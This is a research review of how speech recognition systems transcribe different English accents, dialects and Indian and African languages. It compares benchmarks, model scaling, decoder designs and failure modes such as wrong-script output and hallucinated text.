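Metzger and colleagues explain the pattern by treating benchmarks as regression tests, the routine checks programmers run to make sure an update hasn't made anything worse. Developers who want to add languages or tasks don't necessarily expect to beat the best English score. They use the standard test sets to show that their models' English performance hasn't dropped too much. MMS and OWSM, Carnegie Mellon's open reconstruction of Whisper, both trail Whisper on some tests, according to their own reports. This practice protects the accents in the test sets, but a new model could do worse for speakers whose accents are missing, such as Nkore speakers, without any change in its reported scores.

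The same thing happened in Turkish without any difference in accent. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) reports that a version of Whisper with about 1,000 hours of extra training on Turkish was the leaderboard's best Turkish model by headline score. It beat the original Whisper on every leaderboard test that resembled its training material, but did worse than the original on noisy recordings and synthetic speech.

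Beck and colleagues' call-centre results allow a closer test because they cover two successive versions of one company's model. From Whisper Large v2 to v3, the average error rate over 14 accents fell from 16.0 to 15.0 percent, and the rate for General American fell from 11.0 to 9.9. But the rate rose for seven accents, including Mexican English (14.3 to 18.4 percent) and South African English (16.2 to 19.1). The overall average fell only because the rate for Indian English dropped from 33.0 to 11.9 percent. The average over the other 13 accents rose from 14.7 to 15.3.

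However, Whisper's results depend heavily on how a long recording is split. When people marked the splits by hand, v3 beat v2 by almost 8 points on average, so v3's worse results for particular accents may be partly due to automatic splitting.

This evidence fits the regression-test explanation but doesn't prove it. Systems might be unstable on rarely recorded accents because they have few examples to learn from, whether or not anyone tests those accents. Including an accent in a benchmark also isn't a sufficient safeguard. OpenAI's original evaluation of Whisper included Common Voice, but Ginjala and colleagues found that the large v3 model had a higher error rate than the small model on Common Voice's Indian speakers (19.0 percent against 17.6), even though its error rate on the whole collection was a third lower. A regression test for accents would need a separate score for each accent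 and a developer willing to delay a release over a bad score.

### How far the long-run results can be trusted

Choosing the accent with the highest error rate guarantees a large gap. It may also pick out groups whose few speakers happened to be hard to transcribe. ALLSTAR has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five per background. The choice also affects Mean Degradation (MD), because a high error rate can change by more percentage points than a low one. If errors double from 2 to 4 percent for one group and from 20 to 40 percent for another, the increases are 2 and 20 points. Part of the difference in MD therefore reflects the original gap in error rates.

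The selection of accents can't explain everything, since Metzger and colleagues also ranked all the accents in each dataset by MD. American English was among the three most stable in all seven datasets that included it. OpenSLR83 was an exception to the general pattern, because four other British accents were more stable than the prestige accent, Standard Southern British English, which came fifth of six. The evidence that prestige accents are more stable is much stronger when American English is compared with non-native accents than when regional accents within Britain are compared.

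Seven of the eight datasets are recordings of people reading aloud. Many of the ALLSTAR sentences last under two seconds, so one wrong word can change a recording's error rate by 20 percentage points or more. The only dataset of spontaneous speech has a single American recording for comparison, made by one of the researchers.

Better samples of spontaneous speech show smaller gaps. Beck and colleagues recorded calls by 10 to 16 speakers of each accent. The 12 systems averaged 7.1 percent errors on General American and 14.8 percent on Singaporean English, the highest rate for any accent. That gap of 7.7 points is smaller than all eight averages Metzger and colleagues found, though it still means about twice as many errors. The systems did better on Australian English, at 6.2 percent, than on General American.

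The 16 systems also had different aims, as Metzger and colleagues acknowledge. A timeline that mixes research models with commercial products shows what has happened across the field, but it is less useful for judging whether the best available system is improving, which is what matters to someone choosing a system.

Recent systems are not consistently better than older ones. *GigaSpeechBench* tested 15 systems on YouTube speech, and ten of them made more errors on Scottish English than Whisper Large v3, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 43.6 percent, against 27.2 percent for Whisper. It also did badly on Korean, so accent is probably not the only reason for its errors. The results can't show whether the gap between Scottish and mainstream accents has changed, because there is no mainstream comparison group.

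### Whether larger models close the gap

Many developers expect accent gaps to fade as models grow and train on more recordings. The best evidence for this comes from Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, who trained a series of speech models that differed only in size or in the amount of data. They found that error rates followed a power law,

WER(x) = βxᵅ,

where x is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and β and α are constants fitted for each language, with α negative. When they went from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, the average error rate on the 50 languages with the least training data fell from 59 to 45 percent. This is a cleaner comparison than the timeline of 16 systems, because nothing but size changed, and the improvement went to languages that developers usually neglect.

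The improvement is also slow. The average error rate fell from 59 to 45 percent with nine times the parameters, which implies an α of about −0.12. At that rate, a model would have to be roughly 280 times as large to halve its errors, though this is a crude extrapolation from two averages. Adding more recordings of the same kind soon stopped improving results for many languages, but recordings from a new source brought large gains for some, including Korean and Polish. The study's main English results are averages over six standard benchmarks, so they don't show how model size affects errors for different accents.

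More hours of training audio alone also made little difference in *OLMoASR* (2025), which trained an English model with 74 million parameters on about 50,000 hours and then on a million. The average error rate fell by 2.1 percentage points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. The model may have been too small to benefit much from the extra audio.

Ginjala and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on accents because they compared smaller and larger versions of three model families. The table shows how the worst-to-best ratio changed from the smallest version to the largest.

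| Family | Parameters | Ratio across accents | Ratio across US ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 to 1.7 billion | 2.7 to 1.8 | 3.7 to 3.0 |
| Whisper | 0.24 to 1.5 billion | 3.2 to 5.3 | 4.0 to 3.1 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 3.3 to 3.7 | 2.5 to 2.3 |

The relative gap between ethnic groups narrowed in all three model families, which is evidence that scale helps. The gap between accents narrowed only in Qwen3-ASR, and that result may not carry over to conversation. In the call-centre recordings, the larger Qwen3-ASR model made about a tenth fewer errors than the smaller one on both General American and its worst accent, so it still made 2.2 times as many errors on the worst accent as on General American.

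Scaling up speech recognition models seems to reduce errors for most speakers, but there is little reason to expect it to close the gaps between accents by itself. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied two individual features of African American speech: shortening the end of a word like "test" to "tes'", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". They used 10,036 recorded utterances from 223 speakers. Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with each feature didn't consistently shrink.

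## Why some accents of English are transcribed worse

The best-known measurement of unequal transcription is now out of date. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It compared short excerpts matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender, with 2,141 from each group and 19.8 hours of audio in total. On average, the five systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate (27 percent against 15) and Apple's the least (45 against 23). More than half the words were wrong in 23 percent of the transcripts for Black speakers, compared with 1.6 percent for white speakers.

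The way people spoke explains these figures better than race does. The median error rate for Black speakers was 20 percent in Rochester, New York, 31 percent in Washington, DC, and 38 percent in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The Rochester rate was close to the 15 and 18 percent at the two Californian sites where the white speakers lived. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English in 150 excerpts and found the fewest per word in Rochester, more in Washington, and the most in Princeville.

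Race and region overlap completely in this sample, because all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California. Recording format also varied, since the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. But the Rochester and Washington interviews were both recorded digitally in 2016, so tape can't explain the difference between those two cities.

Systems have improved a lot since then, but Black speakers still get the worst transcripts. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models on seven ethnic groups, and Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. Their error rate with the best model was 8.5 percent, but the test used voice commands, which are probably easier to transcribe than interviews.

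Accents from outside the US show a similar gap. In *CARB*, Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026) recorded 138 people from 54 countries reading short answers to questions, and had three English tutors rate the strength of each accent. Across eight recognizers, the error rate was roughly twice as high for speakers rated as heavily accented as for those rated as native. Metzger and colleagues showed that such gaps did not reliably close over time in systems released from 2021 to 2025.

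### Pronunciation

A recognizer could do badly on a dialect because of its words, its grammar or its sounds. Koenecke and colleagues checked each in turn.

To check vocabulary, the researchers listed every word that each system had written anywhere in its transcripts. Google's list covered 98.7 percent of the words Black speakers used and 98.6 percent of those white speakers used, so gaps in vocabulary weren't the problem.

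For grammar and phrasing, they used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(word | the words before it))

Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point, so a lower value means the text is easier to predict. Under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the Black speakers' excerpts had a perplexity of 45 and the white speakers' 55. The Black speakers' excerpts also had lower perplexity under two other models. By this measure, their sentences should have been slightly easier to transcribe, partly because they contained fewer different words. The companies' own language models weren't public, so GPT-2 is only a stand-in.

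The remaining explanation was the sound of the speech. Koenecke and colleagues found 206 pairs of clips in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age said the same short phrase, such as "and then a lot of the". The systems' average error rate was about 19 percent for the Black speakers and 10 percent for the white speakers. The gap in percentage points is smaller than in the full interviews, but the ratio is about the same. Since the words were identical, the difference has to come from pronunciation, rhythm or the recordings. The test doesn't cover sentences such as "he a pastor", which leave out "is" and have no matching version from a white speaker.

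*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify the sounds responsible, and removed the regional difference by using recordings of 16 people from Washington State: four African American, four white, four Chicano and four Yakama (a Native American people). Everyone read words in the frame "write ___ today". Four commercial systems, tested in 2022, averaged error rates of 20 percent for African American speakers, 15 percent for white speakers, 23 percent for Chicano speakers and 21 percent for Yakama speakers. The gap between African American and white speakers was much smaller than in the 2020 study, but it appeared even with the region, words and recording conditions held constant.

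Linguists had already noted how each person pronounced each word. Scott and colleagues compared these notes with the dictionary pronunciation of whatever word the software wrote. If someone said "caught" and the software wrote "cot", the mismatch was in the vowel. They did this for eleven features of pronunciation and singled out two vowel patterns:

- **"Cot" and "caught":** some speakers keep these vowels apart, while others pronounce the two words alike. With Google's system, errors coincided with the distinction five times for African American speakers and once for white speakers.
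- **"Pin" and "pen":** some speakers pronounce these alike. With Google's system, errors coincided with this four times for African American speakers and once for white speakers.

The counts are too small to support Scott and colleagues' conclusion that vowel differences like these drive the gap. The three features with published counts (the third is shortening "test" to "tes'") coincided with 13 of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the African American speakers. The white speakers also kept "cot" and "caught" apart almost as often as the African American speakers, 4.0 times per person against 4.3, but mostly with fewer errors. So the distinction can't be the only cause of even the errors that coincide with it.

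The study is good evidence that pronunciation affects transcription when everyone reads the same words, but only weak evidence about which pronunciations matter most. Mojarad and Tang's much larger study is a better guide to the effects of single features, and it did find extra errors where speakers shortened the ends of words.

### First language

Many people who speak English with an accent learned it after another language, and their first language affects how well the software transcribes them. In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham (2025) tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English and grouped the speakers by how their first language uses pitch and stress. In tonal languages, such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, pitch distinguishes one word from another. NVIDIA's Canary-1B model had an average error rate of about 10 percent for speakers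 of tonal languages, compared with 5.5 percent for speakers of languages that use stress instead, such as English and Spanish. The other Canary models showed the same pattern.

Roll and Graham suggest that speakers of tonal languages carry habits of pitch and rhythm into English, and that these habits cause transcription errors. That is plausible, but tonal languages tend to differ from English in other ways too. Mandarin and Vietnamese, for instance, allow few consonants at the end of a syllable, so their speakers may drop or soften the ends of English words. The comparison included only 21 speakers of tonal languages and five native English speakers, and it doesn't adjust for how well people spoke English.

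Other data give only partial support. In the recordings by Al-Ali and colleagues, speakers of Sino-Tibetan and Niger-Congo languages, most of which are tonal, were among the hardest to transcribe for every model. But so were speakers of Japanese, which isn't tonal in this sense.

Results from the voice commands that Ginjala and colleagues used are evidence against the idea that a tonal first language causes more transcription errors. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model, got 4.6 percent of words wrong for Mandarin speakers and 5.1 percent for native English speakers. The native group is a poor baseline, since it includes many of the Black speakers whom the models transcribe badly. But non-native speakers with tonal first languages weren't clearly transcribed worse than other non-native speakers. The error rate was 2.6 percent for speakers of Cantonese, which is tonal, and 4.9 percent for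 speakers of Indonesian, which isn't. These groups were small, and people in the US who record voice commands probably speak better English than many of the learners in Roll and Graham's data. A tonal first language may well be a marker for other difficulties rather than a cause of the errors.

A non-native accent doesn't always lead to a bad transcript. *A Perception-Based L2 Speech Intelligibility Indicator* (2025) cites earlier work which found that Whisper transcribes Swedish and German accents more accurately than British ones.

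Roll and Graham also report that the relative gap between native and non-native speakers widens as models improve. The non-native error rate was 244 percent higher than the native rate for the smallest version of Whisper and 504 percent higher for the medium version. Part of the gap comes from the test material, because the non-native recordings included learners' spoken exams, which are hard to transcribe, and no native speakers took the same exams.

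The Speech Accent Archive allows a fairer comparison because everyone reads the same paragraph. On these recordings, the smallest Whisper model had error rates of 3.6 percent for native English speakers and 11.9 percent for non-native speakers. The medium model's rates were 1.0 and 4.6 percent. The ratio of the non-native error rate to the native rate was therefore higher for the medium model, at 4.6 compared with 3.3, but the gap between them was smaller, at 3.6 percentage points compared with 8.3.

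### Training data

Koenecke and colleagues thought the likely cause of the racial gap was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. Most researchers would probably accept some version of this explanation, but it is hard to test because developers rarely publish how many hours of each accent they used.

Public collections suggest that training data includes little speech in some accents of English. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, includes 15 European accents of English, but Metzger and colleagues calculate that these accents make up only 29 of its 1,800 transcribed hours.

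The best evidence that the amount of training audio matters comes from comparing languages. Whisper writes text in pieces, often parts of words, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next piece. Liang compared these probabilities across languages that use the Latin alphabet. Whisper ranked the correct piece nearer the top, gave its chosen piece a higher probability and made fewer errors for languages with more training audio. An underrepresented accent may leave the model similarly uncertain. But accents of one language share most of their words and sounds, so an accent with few recordings can benefit from recordings of the others in a way an isolated language can't.

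The accent with the most hours of training data does not always seem to get the best transcripts. On Common Voice, all nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested made fewer errors on Canadian and Australian accents than on US ones. Yet mainstream US English dominates the public collections, and there is no obvious reason to expect the opposite in private ones. The ranking may be partly luck, because the Canadian and Australian samples had only about 100 recordings each and the speakers read different sentences. The "US" label may also cover a wide range of regional and ethnic accents, some far from the mainstream one. Similarity to the speech in the training data may matter more than the number of hours with a given label.

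Besides accent, training data differ in type of recording and speaking style. Wav2Vec2, an older model trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, got 1.8 percent of words wrong on new audiobook recordings and 32.2 percent wrong on the voice commands. It did badly even on white speakers, so most of the extra errors probably came from the change in recordings and speaking style.

### Likely words in place of unfamiliar sounds

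A recognizer also takes account of which words are likely. In the classic design, it chooses the word sequence W that maximizes

P(A | W) × P(W),

where A is the audio. P(A | W) measures how well the sounds fit the words, and P(W) is how probable the words are in the first place. Newer systems combine the two in one network, but their decoder, the part that writes the text, still favours likely wording.

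Suppose a student answers a biology question with a word that sounds like "spices". The sounds fit "spices" twice as well as "species", but "species" is ten times as probable in this context. Multiplying the two makes "species" five times as likely overall, so the system transcribes "species". That is correct if the student meant "species" and has an accent that makes the vowel sound different, but if the student really said "spices", the system has replaced a correct transcription with a wrong one.

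Al-Ali and colleagues had speakers read right and wrong answers to questions, then transcribed each answer alone and with a recording of the question before it. Adding the question reduced the overall error rate by 2 to 8 percent, with the largest gains for single-word answers and for medium or heavy accents. But it also made every model more likely to transcribe a wrong answer as the expected one. Guessing likely words therefore helps accented speakers most when they say something predictable, but can cause errors when they don't, as in a pronunciation test or when someone gives an unusual name.

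Single words are especially hard to transcribe because there are no surrounding words to help identify them. Error rates were 34 to 68 percent for one-word answers, depending on the model, and 7 to 24 percent for full sentences. A voice menu that asks callers to say one word therefore removes much of the context that helps a system recognize accented speech.

Speech systems that favour likely wording can also make errors on a dialect's grammar. Koenecke and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor", where a higher number means less predictable wording. "Where they from" scored 570, compared with 20 for "where are they from". A decoder that scored wording similarly would tend to add the missing verb. However, these examples come from a set of only five selected phrases, and the Black speakers' excerpts as a whole had lower perplexity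 than the white speakers'.

### Whether language-model decoders make recognition fairer

Some recent recognizers use a large language model as the decoder. Since such models learn from text that is mostly in standard English, they could plausibly make the problem worse. Ginjala and colleagues tested this with about 43,000 recordings, some 16,400 from Common Voice and 26,500 from Fair-Speech, the collection of US voice commands. Their nine models fall into three designs:

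- **No language model:** Wav2Vec2 converts sounds directly into letters.
- **A decoder trained on transcripts:** three sizes of Whisper learned which words are likely from the text paired with their training audio.
- **A large language model as decoder:** two Qwen3-ASR models from Alibaba, Canary-Qwen from NVIDIA and two Granite models from IBM feed the audio into a language model that has already learned from text.

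The table shows word error rates in percent. The accent results come from Common Voice and the results by ethnicity from Fair-Speech.

| Model | Indian accent | US accent | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 41.6 | 26.3 |
| Whisper small | 17.6 | 11.5 | 18.6 | 10.5 |
| Whisper medium | 13.2 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| Whisper large v3 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
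| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.1 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.8 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 7.2 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Granite-2B | 10.4 | 8.3 | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| Granite-8B | 12.9 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 |

Whisper large v3 was an exception, with an error rate of 7.5 percent for US accents and 19.0 percent for Indian ones, compared with 13.2 percent for Whisper medium on Indian accents. The large model recognized Indian speakers' words better, substituting the wrong word 8.3 percent of the time, against 10.0 percent for medium, but it also added words they had not said. These insertions made up half of its errors on Indian accents, and 43 percent of the inserted words were repetition loops. For a sentence about an officer named Boyd, it wrote "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of".

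A few runaway transcripts can produce a result like this. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 19.0 percent figure runs from 9.5 to 43.5 percent and contains the whole interval for Whisper medium. So large v3 may not be worse than medium for a typical Indian speaker, but it failed in a way that medium didn't on these recordings. Ginjala and colleagues also used the simplest decoding method, which always takes the most probable next piece of text. Products that detect and retry repetitive output might avoid many of the loops.

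All five models in the table with a large language model had a lower error rate on Indian accents than any version of Whisper, and a smaller gap between Indian and US accents. The largest of these gaps, 3.6 points for the smaller Qwen3 model, was below Whisper medium's 4.4.

The gap in error rates between Black and white Americans, however, is wider in the five newer models than in Whisper large v3. Whisper's gap is 0.8 points, too small to be statistically reliable, while the newer models have gaps of 3.4 to 8.0. The better of the two Qwen3 models made fewer errors than Whisper for both groups, but it cut the error rate by about 70 percent for white speakers and by less than 20 percent for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that language-model decoders don't amplify racial bias, because the ratio between the error rates of the worst and best ethnic groups was no higher than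 with Whisper. But Whisper's best group was Asian speakers, and it did unusually badly on white speakers, so this ratio doesn't measure the gap between Black and white speakers.

These comparisons can't isolate the decoder's effect, because the models also differ in their training data, as Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge. Al-Ali and colleagues tested a smaller change to the decoder more cleanly, by comparing three NVIDIA Parakeet models with the same size and training data. The model that doesn't use the words it has already output had an overall error rate of 20 percent, while the two that do had 15 and 14 percent. Most of the speakers were non-native, so some sensitivity to likely wording seems to improve the transcription of non-native speech on balance.

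Heavy compression of the audio before it reaches the language model may also contribute. Ginjala and colleagues argue that it removes the fine detail needed to recognize accents. Among the models of around two billion parameters, the ratio between the worst- and best-transcribed accents was 1.8 for Qwen3, which compresses least, 2.0 for Canary and 3.3 for Granite, which compresses most. However, these are only three models from three companies, and the pattern reversed for ethnicity, where Granite had a lower ratio than Qwen3. The hypothesis is reasonable and could be tested by varying the compression within one model.

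Tests on clean recordings can also make some systems look fairer than they are. Ginjala and colleagues repeated their tests with added noise, echo, silence and gaps, for a total of 216 runs. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the fairest model in quiet conditions, but with moderate background noise its error rate rose from 7.8 to 11.3 percent for Indian accents and fell from 4.6 to 3.9 percent for Canadian ones. The ratio between its error rates for the worst and best accents rose from 1.8 to 3.0.

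Inserting silence equal to 75 percent of a recording's length raised the large Whisper model's error rate for accents from England from 7.7 to 30.4 percent, but lowered it for Indian accents. Cutting out 30 percent of the audio made error rates more equal across accents, but only because every model then transcribed all of them badly.

A large language model in the decoder seems to improve transcription of Indian accents, at least when people read sentences aloud in quiet surroundings. There is little sign that it brings accuracy for Black Americans closer to accuracy for white Americans. None of these tests covers spontaneous conversation.

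### Whether people find the same accents hard

*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) compared Apple's Siri and Google Assistant with human listeners. The two assistants transcribed three sets of recordings by non-native speakers. Five human experts also transcribed one of the sets, 40 spoken answers from the TOEFL English exam by speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish. Only the assistants' accuracy depended on the speaker's first language, which suggests that the gaps between accents are not simply due to some being harder for people to understand.

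This is evidence against the reply, because the assistants didn't recognize all the accents equally well, even though the experts found them about equally clear. But experts in second-language speech have probably had more practice with accents than most people. Forty answers may also be too few to reveal a modest difference between groups. The comparison covered only non-native accents, so it doesn't show that people understand them as easily as native ones.

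In the 2020 interviews, human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16 percent of the excerpts from the African American collection and 11 percent of those from California, so people also had slightly more trouble with the African American collection. But when Koenecke and colleagues dropped the excerpts with questionable content, their results were nearly identical. The systems did worse on Black speakers even where the human transcribers had understood every word.

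Al-Ali and colleagues asked their three tutors to judge whether individual answers were pronounced acceptably. Whisper made errors in about 40 percent of the accented answers that the tutors accepted, and the older Wav2Vec2 models in 71 to 80 percent. These figures probably overstate the difference between people and software. The judgments cover only two speakers, many of the answers were single words, and accepting a pronunciation is easier than transcribing an unknown word. The tutors also disagreed on 32 percent of the recordings. Still, a reading app built on any of these models would mark some answers wrong that a teacher would have accepted.

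People and software also react differently to changes unrelated to accent. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) reports that Whisper's error rate doesn't rise and fall with that of human listeners when the speed of speech varies, and advises caution about using a recognizer to measure intelligibility.

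## Transcription across languages and regional dialects

The accuracy of speech recognizers can vary far more between languages than between accents of English. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Voice of India, a test made from unscripted phone conversations by 36,691 people in 15 Indian languages. Bhogale and colleagues tested 14 systems on it and measured word error rate using the version that accepts any valid spelling. The table gives error rates for four of the systems, in percent.

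| System | Hindi | Bhojpuri | Maithili | Tamil | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio (Sarvam, India) | 5.0 | 20.9 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 6.0 | 18.4 | 25.6 | 15.7 | 21.7 |
| OmniASR LLM 7B (Meta) | 13.7 | 31.4 | 48.2 | 43.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 33.9 | 49.0 | 60.4 | 64.2 | 97.0 |

Sarvam's system had the lowest or joint-lowest rate in 12 of the 15 languages. Bhogale and colleagues treat 20 percent as a rough limit for practical use, and no system stayed below it in all 15 languages.

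Tests on read speech would have revealed little of GPT-4o Transcribe's difficulty with Tamil phone calls. Josh Talks reports that the model got 18.6 percent of words wrong on the Tamil part of FLEURS, which is read speech, and 64.2 percent wrong on Tamil phone calls, even with the more lenient scoring. Sarvam's error rate was 14.2 percent on both.

The ranking may slightly favour IndicConformer, an open recognizer that was one of the 14 systems. The transcribers corrected drafts made by software, and IndicConformer produced the drafts for Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. It came first or second in those four languages and no better than fourth in any other. Six rounds of checking should have removed most of its mistakes, and the team may have picked it for those languages because it was already good at them, but its scores there still deserve some caution.

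### Differences by place, gender and income

Bhogale and colleagues also mapped error rates by district, averaging four systems that cover all 15 languages. The rates ran from about 4 percent in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to about 44 percent in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Much of that range reflects differences between languages, since Nainital is mainly Hindi-speaking and Mannarakkat mainly Malayalam-speaking. But the rates also vary widely across northern India. Most districts in the Hindi belt, from Rajasthan to Uttar Pradesh, were below 10 percent, while Josh Talks reports 38.5 percent for Gorakhpur and 44 percent for Chhapra, where many people speak Bhojpuri.

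The figures for single districts are unreliable. The Bhojpuri recordings come from 390 people in 99 districts, or about four per district, and the Hindi ones from about 14 per district. By the earlier formula, a comparison needs roughly 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point gap. The highest and lowest figures among the 675 districts therefore partly reflect chance, and the broad regional pattern is more reliable than either extreme.

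Transcription is much less accurate for some people who live outside their home region. Speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, had error rates of 55 to 65 percent when they lived in Tamil Nadu, in the south, while the best systems got about 17 percent of words wrong across all Chhattisgarhi speakers. It isn't clear why location would matter. These speakers may mix in Tamil words or have worse connections, or there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate, since the whole Chhattisgarhi sample has only 349 people. The result is a good reason to test migrants separately, but it doesn't establish how badly systems perform for them in general.

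Gaps by gender and income were much smaller. Bhogale and colleagues found error rates 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points higher for men and call the difference small, while Josh Talks describes a "male-speaker penalty" of 19 to 21 percent. These findings are compatible, because 4 points is a fifth of a 20 percent error rate. Error rates were slightly higher for people with higher incomes, possibly because they mix in more English. For Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio, the variation between income groups was under 2 percent.

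### How a system fails on a language

The simplest failure is not supporting a language at all. Microsoft's standard transcriber lacks seven of the 15 languages, including Telugu, Gujarati and Kannada, according to Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026). Missing languages don't count against a system's average, so a product that supports only a few easy languages can look better than one that supports all 15.

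A system may also detect the wrong language. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) found that Scribe v2 wrote 7 percent of the Urdu recordings in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Those recordings contained more than half of its Urdu word errors. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, and the software had mostly recognized the words. When the testers converted only the script, the Urdu error rate fell by 7.6 points from 17.9 percent. The same conversion barely helped in Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Odia or Telugu, where the software had also misrecognized the speech.

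Scribe v2 chose the wrong script more often for longer Urdu recordings, making this error in under 1 percent of those shorter than three seconds and almost 19 percent of those longer than 14 seconds. In the other five languages, longer recordings had fewer such errors, as one would expect if the only cause were too little audio. Gemini 3 Pro never used the wrong script on these recordings, so the confusion is avoidable.

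Word error rates above 100 percent can come from invented text. A system that writes every word in the wrong language will have a rate of around 100 percent, and a few extra words will push it higher. This could explain why AssemblyAI's Universal had rates of 101 to 108 percent in six languages. GPT-4o Mini Transcribe's rate of 167.8 percent on Malayalam is too high for that explanation, because it requires at least 68 added words for every 100 spoken.

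When a Hindi speaker said the name of the film star Amitabh Bachchan, Whisper Large v3 Turbo transcribed it as "I m not a cent" and xAI's Grok transcribed it as "I am David Chen". Several other systems got the name right.

Invented text can also be too rare to affect the error rate much. Microsoft's transcriber wrote a clock time in about 2 percent of recordings in which nobody had mentioned one. For example, it turned the Bengali for "two calls" into "2:00". Josh Talks attributes this to a formatting step that runs after recognition. Six other systems never inserted a false time on the same recordings. In a call about an appointment or a dose, a plausible but false time could do more damage than a garbled word that the reader would notice.

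Another failure is to treat a dialect as the standard language. Bhojpuri has more than 50 million speakers, according to NCN Online's *Global speech AI struggles to understand India*, but India's census counts it as a form of Hindi. Bhogale and colleagues followed the census, so they ran Bhojpuri speech as Hindi when a system had no Bhojpuri setting and didn't respond to a prompt naming the dialect. Amazon's transcriber got 6.8 percent of words wrong in Hindi and 36 percent in Bhojpuri.

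Some of the lost words don't exist in standard Hindi. Bhojpuri speakers say "naikhe" for "is not", and Microsoft's transcriber got it wrong about two-thirds of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the best competitor. Across eight languages, Microsoft's transcriber left out 6 percent of all negations, compared with 1 percent for the best competitor.

The census also affects how the failures appear in the results. All 14 systems have a score for Bhojpuri because it counts as Hindi, but only eight have one for Maithili, which the census lists as a separate language. A company whose software handles neither would have a high error rate for Bhojpuri and a blank for Maithili, though speakers of either language would have much the same experience.

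Code-switching causes its own errors. Indian conversations contain many English words, which the benchmark accepts in either script. Even so, Microsoft's transcriber got 29 percent of them wrong, compared with 10 to 14 percent for six competitors. In 0.14 percent of recordings, Scribe v2 replaced an English word with one from a third language. In one Hindi conversation, it wrote the Korean word for "environment" where the speaker had said "hygiene", which is hard to explain as mishearing because the two words are related in meaning but not in sound.

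*Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) notes that projects collecting African speech often exclude slang, code-switching and background noise. Its own benchmark for Bambara, a language of Mali, deliberately tests a "pure" version of the language, so a good score wouldn't guarantee accurate transcription in a market in Bamako.

### What it means to support a language

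When a company says its software supports a language, it may mean only that the software accepts the language as a setting, or that the training data included it. Neither guarantees a usable transcript. Bhogale and colleagues used roughly the first definition to decide which scores to report.

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, has the widest coverage so far, at more than 1,600 languages. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) required each language to have transcribed recordings and an established writing system that its speakers use. They mostly followed the international list of language codes, but separated some varieties that share a code, such as Vallader and Sutsilvan Romansh in Switzerland. They commissioned new recordings for 348 languages, aiming for ten paid speakers per language, each talking for an hour in response to open questions.

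Speakers who checked small samples from 206 languages found recordings or transcripts under the wrong language code for 20 of the languages. Keren and colleagues single out Arabic and Fula, a West African language, as especially difficult to label. Each name covers many regional varieties, and speakers don't always agree on what to call them.

The main results are character error rates, which measure errors in characters instead of whole words. The largest model got no more than 10 percent of characters wrong in 1,237 of the 1,570 languages in one analysis. Among languages with less than ten hours of transcribed training speech, it met that standard in 195 of 546, and its average error rate was 18 percent.

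Meta's standard of 10 percent wrong characters allows a higher percentage of wrong words, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*, tested the same model on 39 African languages. The median error rate was 9 percent for characters and 34 percent for words. A language could therefore meet Meta's standard while the software gets a third of the words wrong.

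The type of speech matters too. Many of the 1,570 results depend on MMS-lab, a collection of clean recordings of mostly religious material by a handful of speakers per language. One version of the model had an average character error rate of 2.9 percent on MMS-lab and 20.3 percent on the newly commissioned conversational recordings. The two collections cover different languages, so the gap reflects more than speaking style, and Keren and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. But people dictating messages will sound more like the speakers in the conversational recordings.

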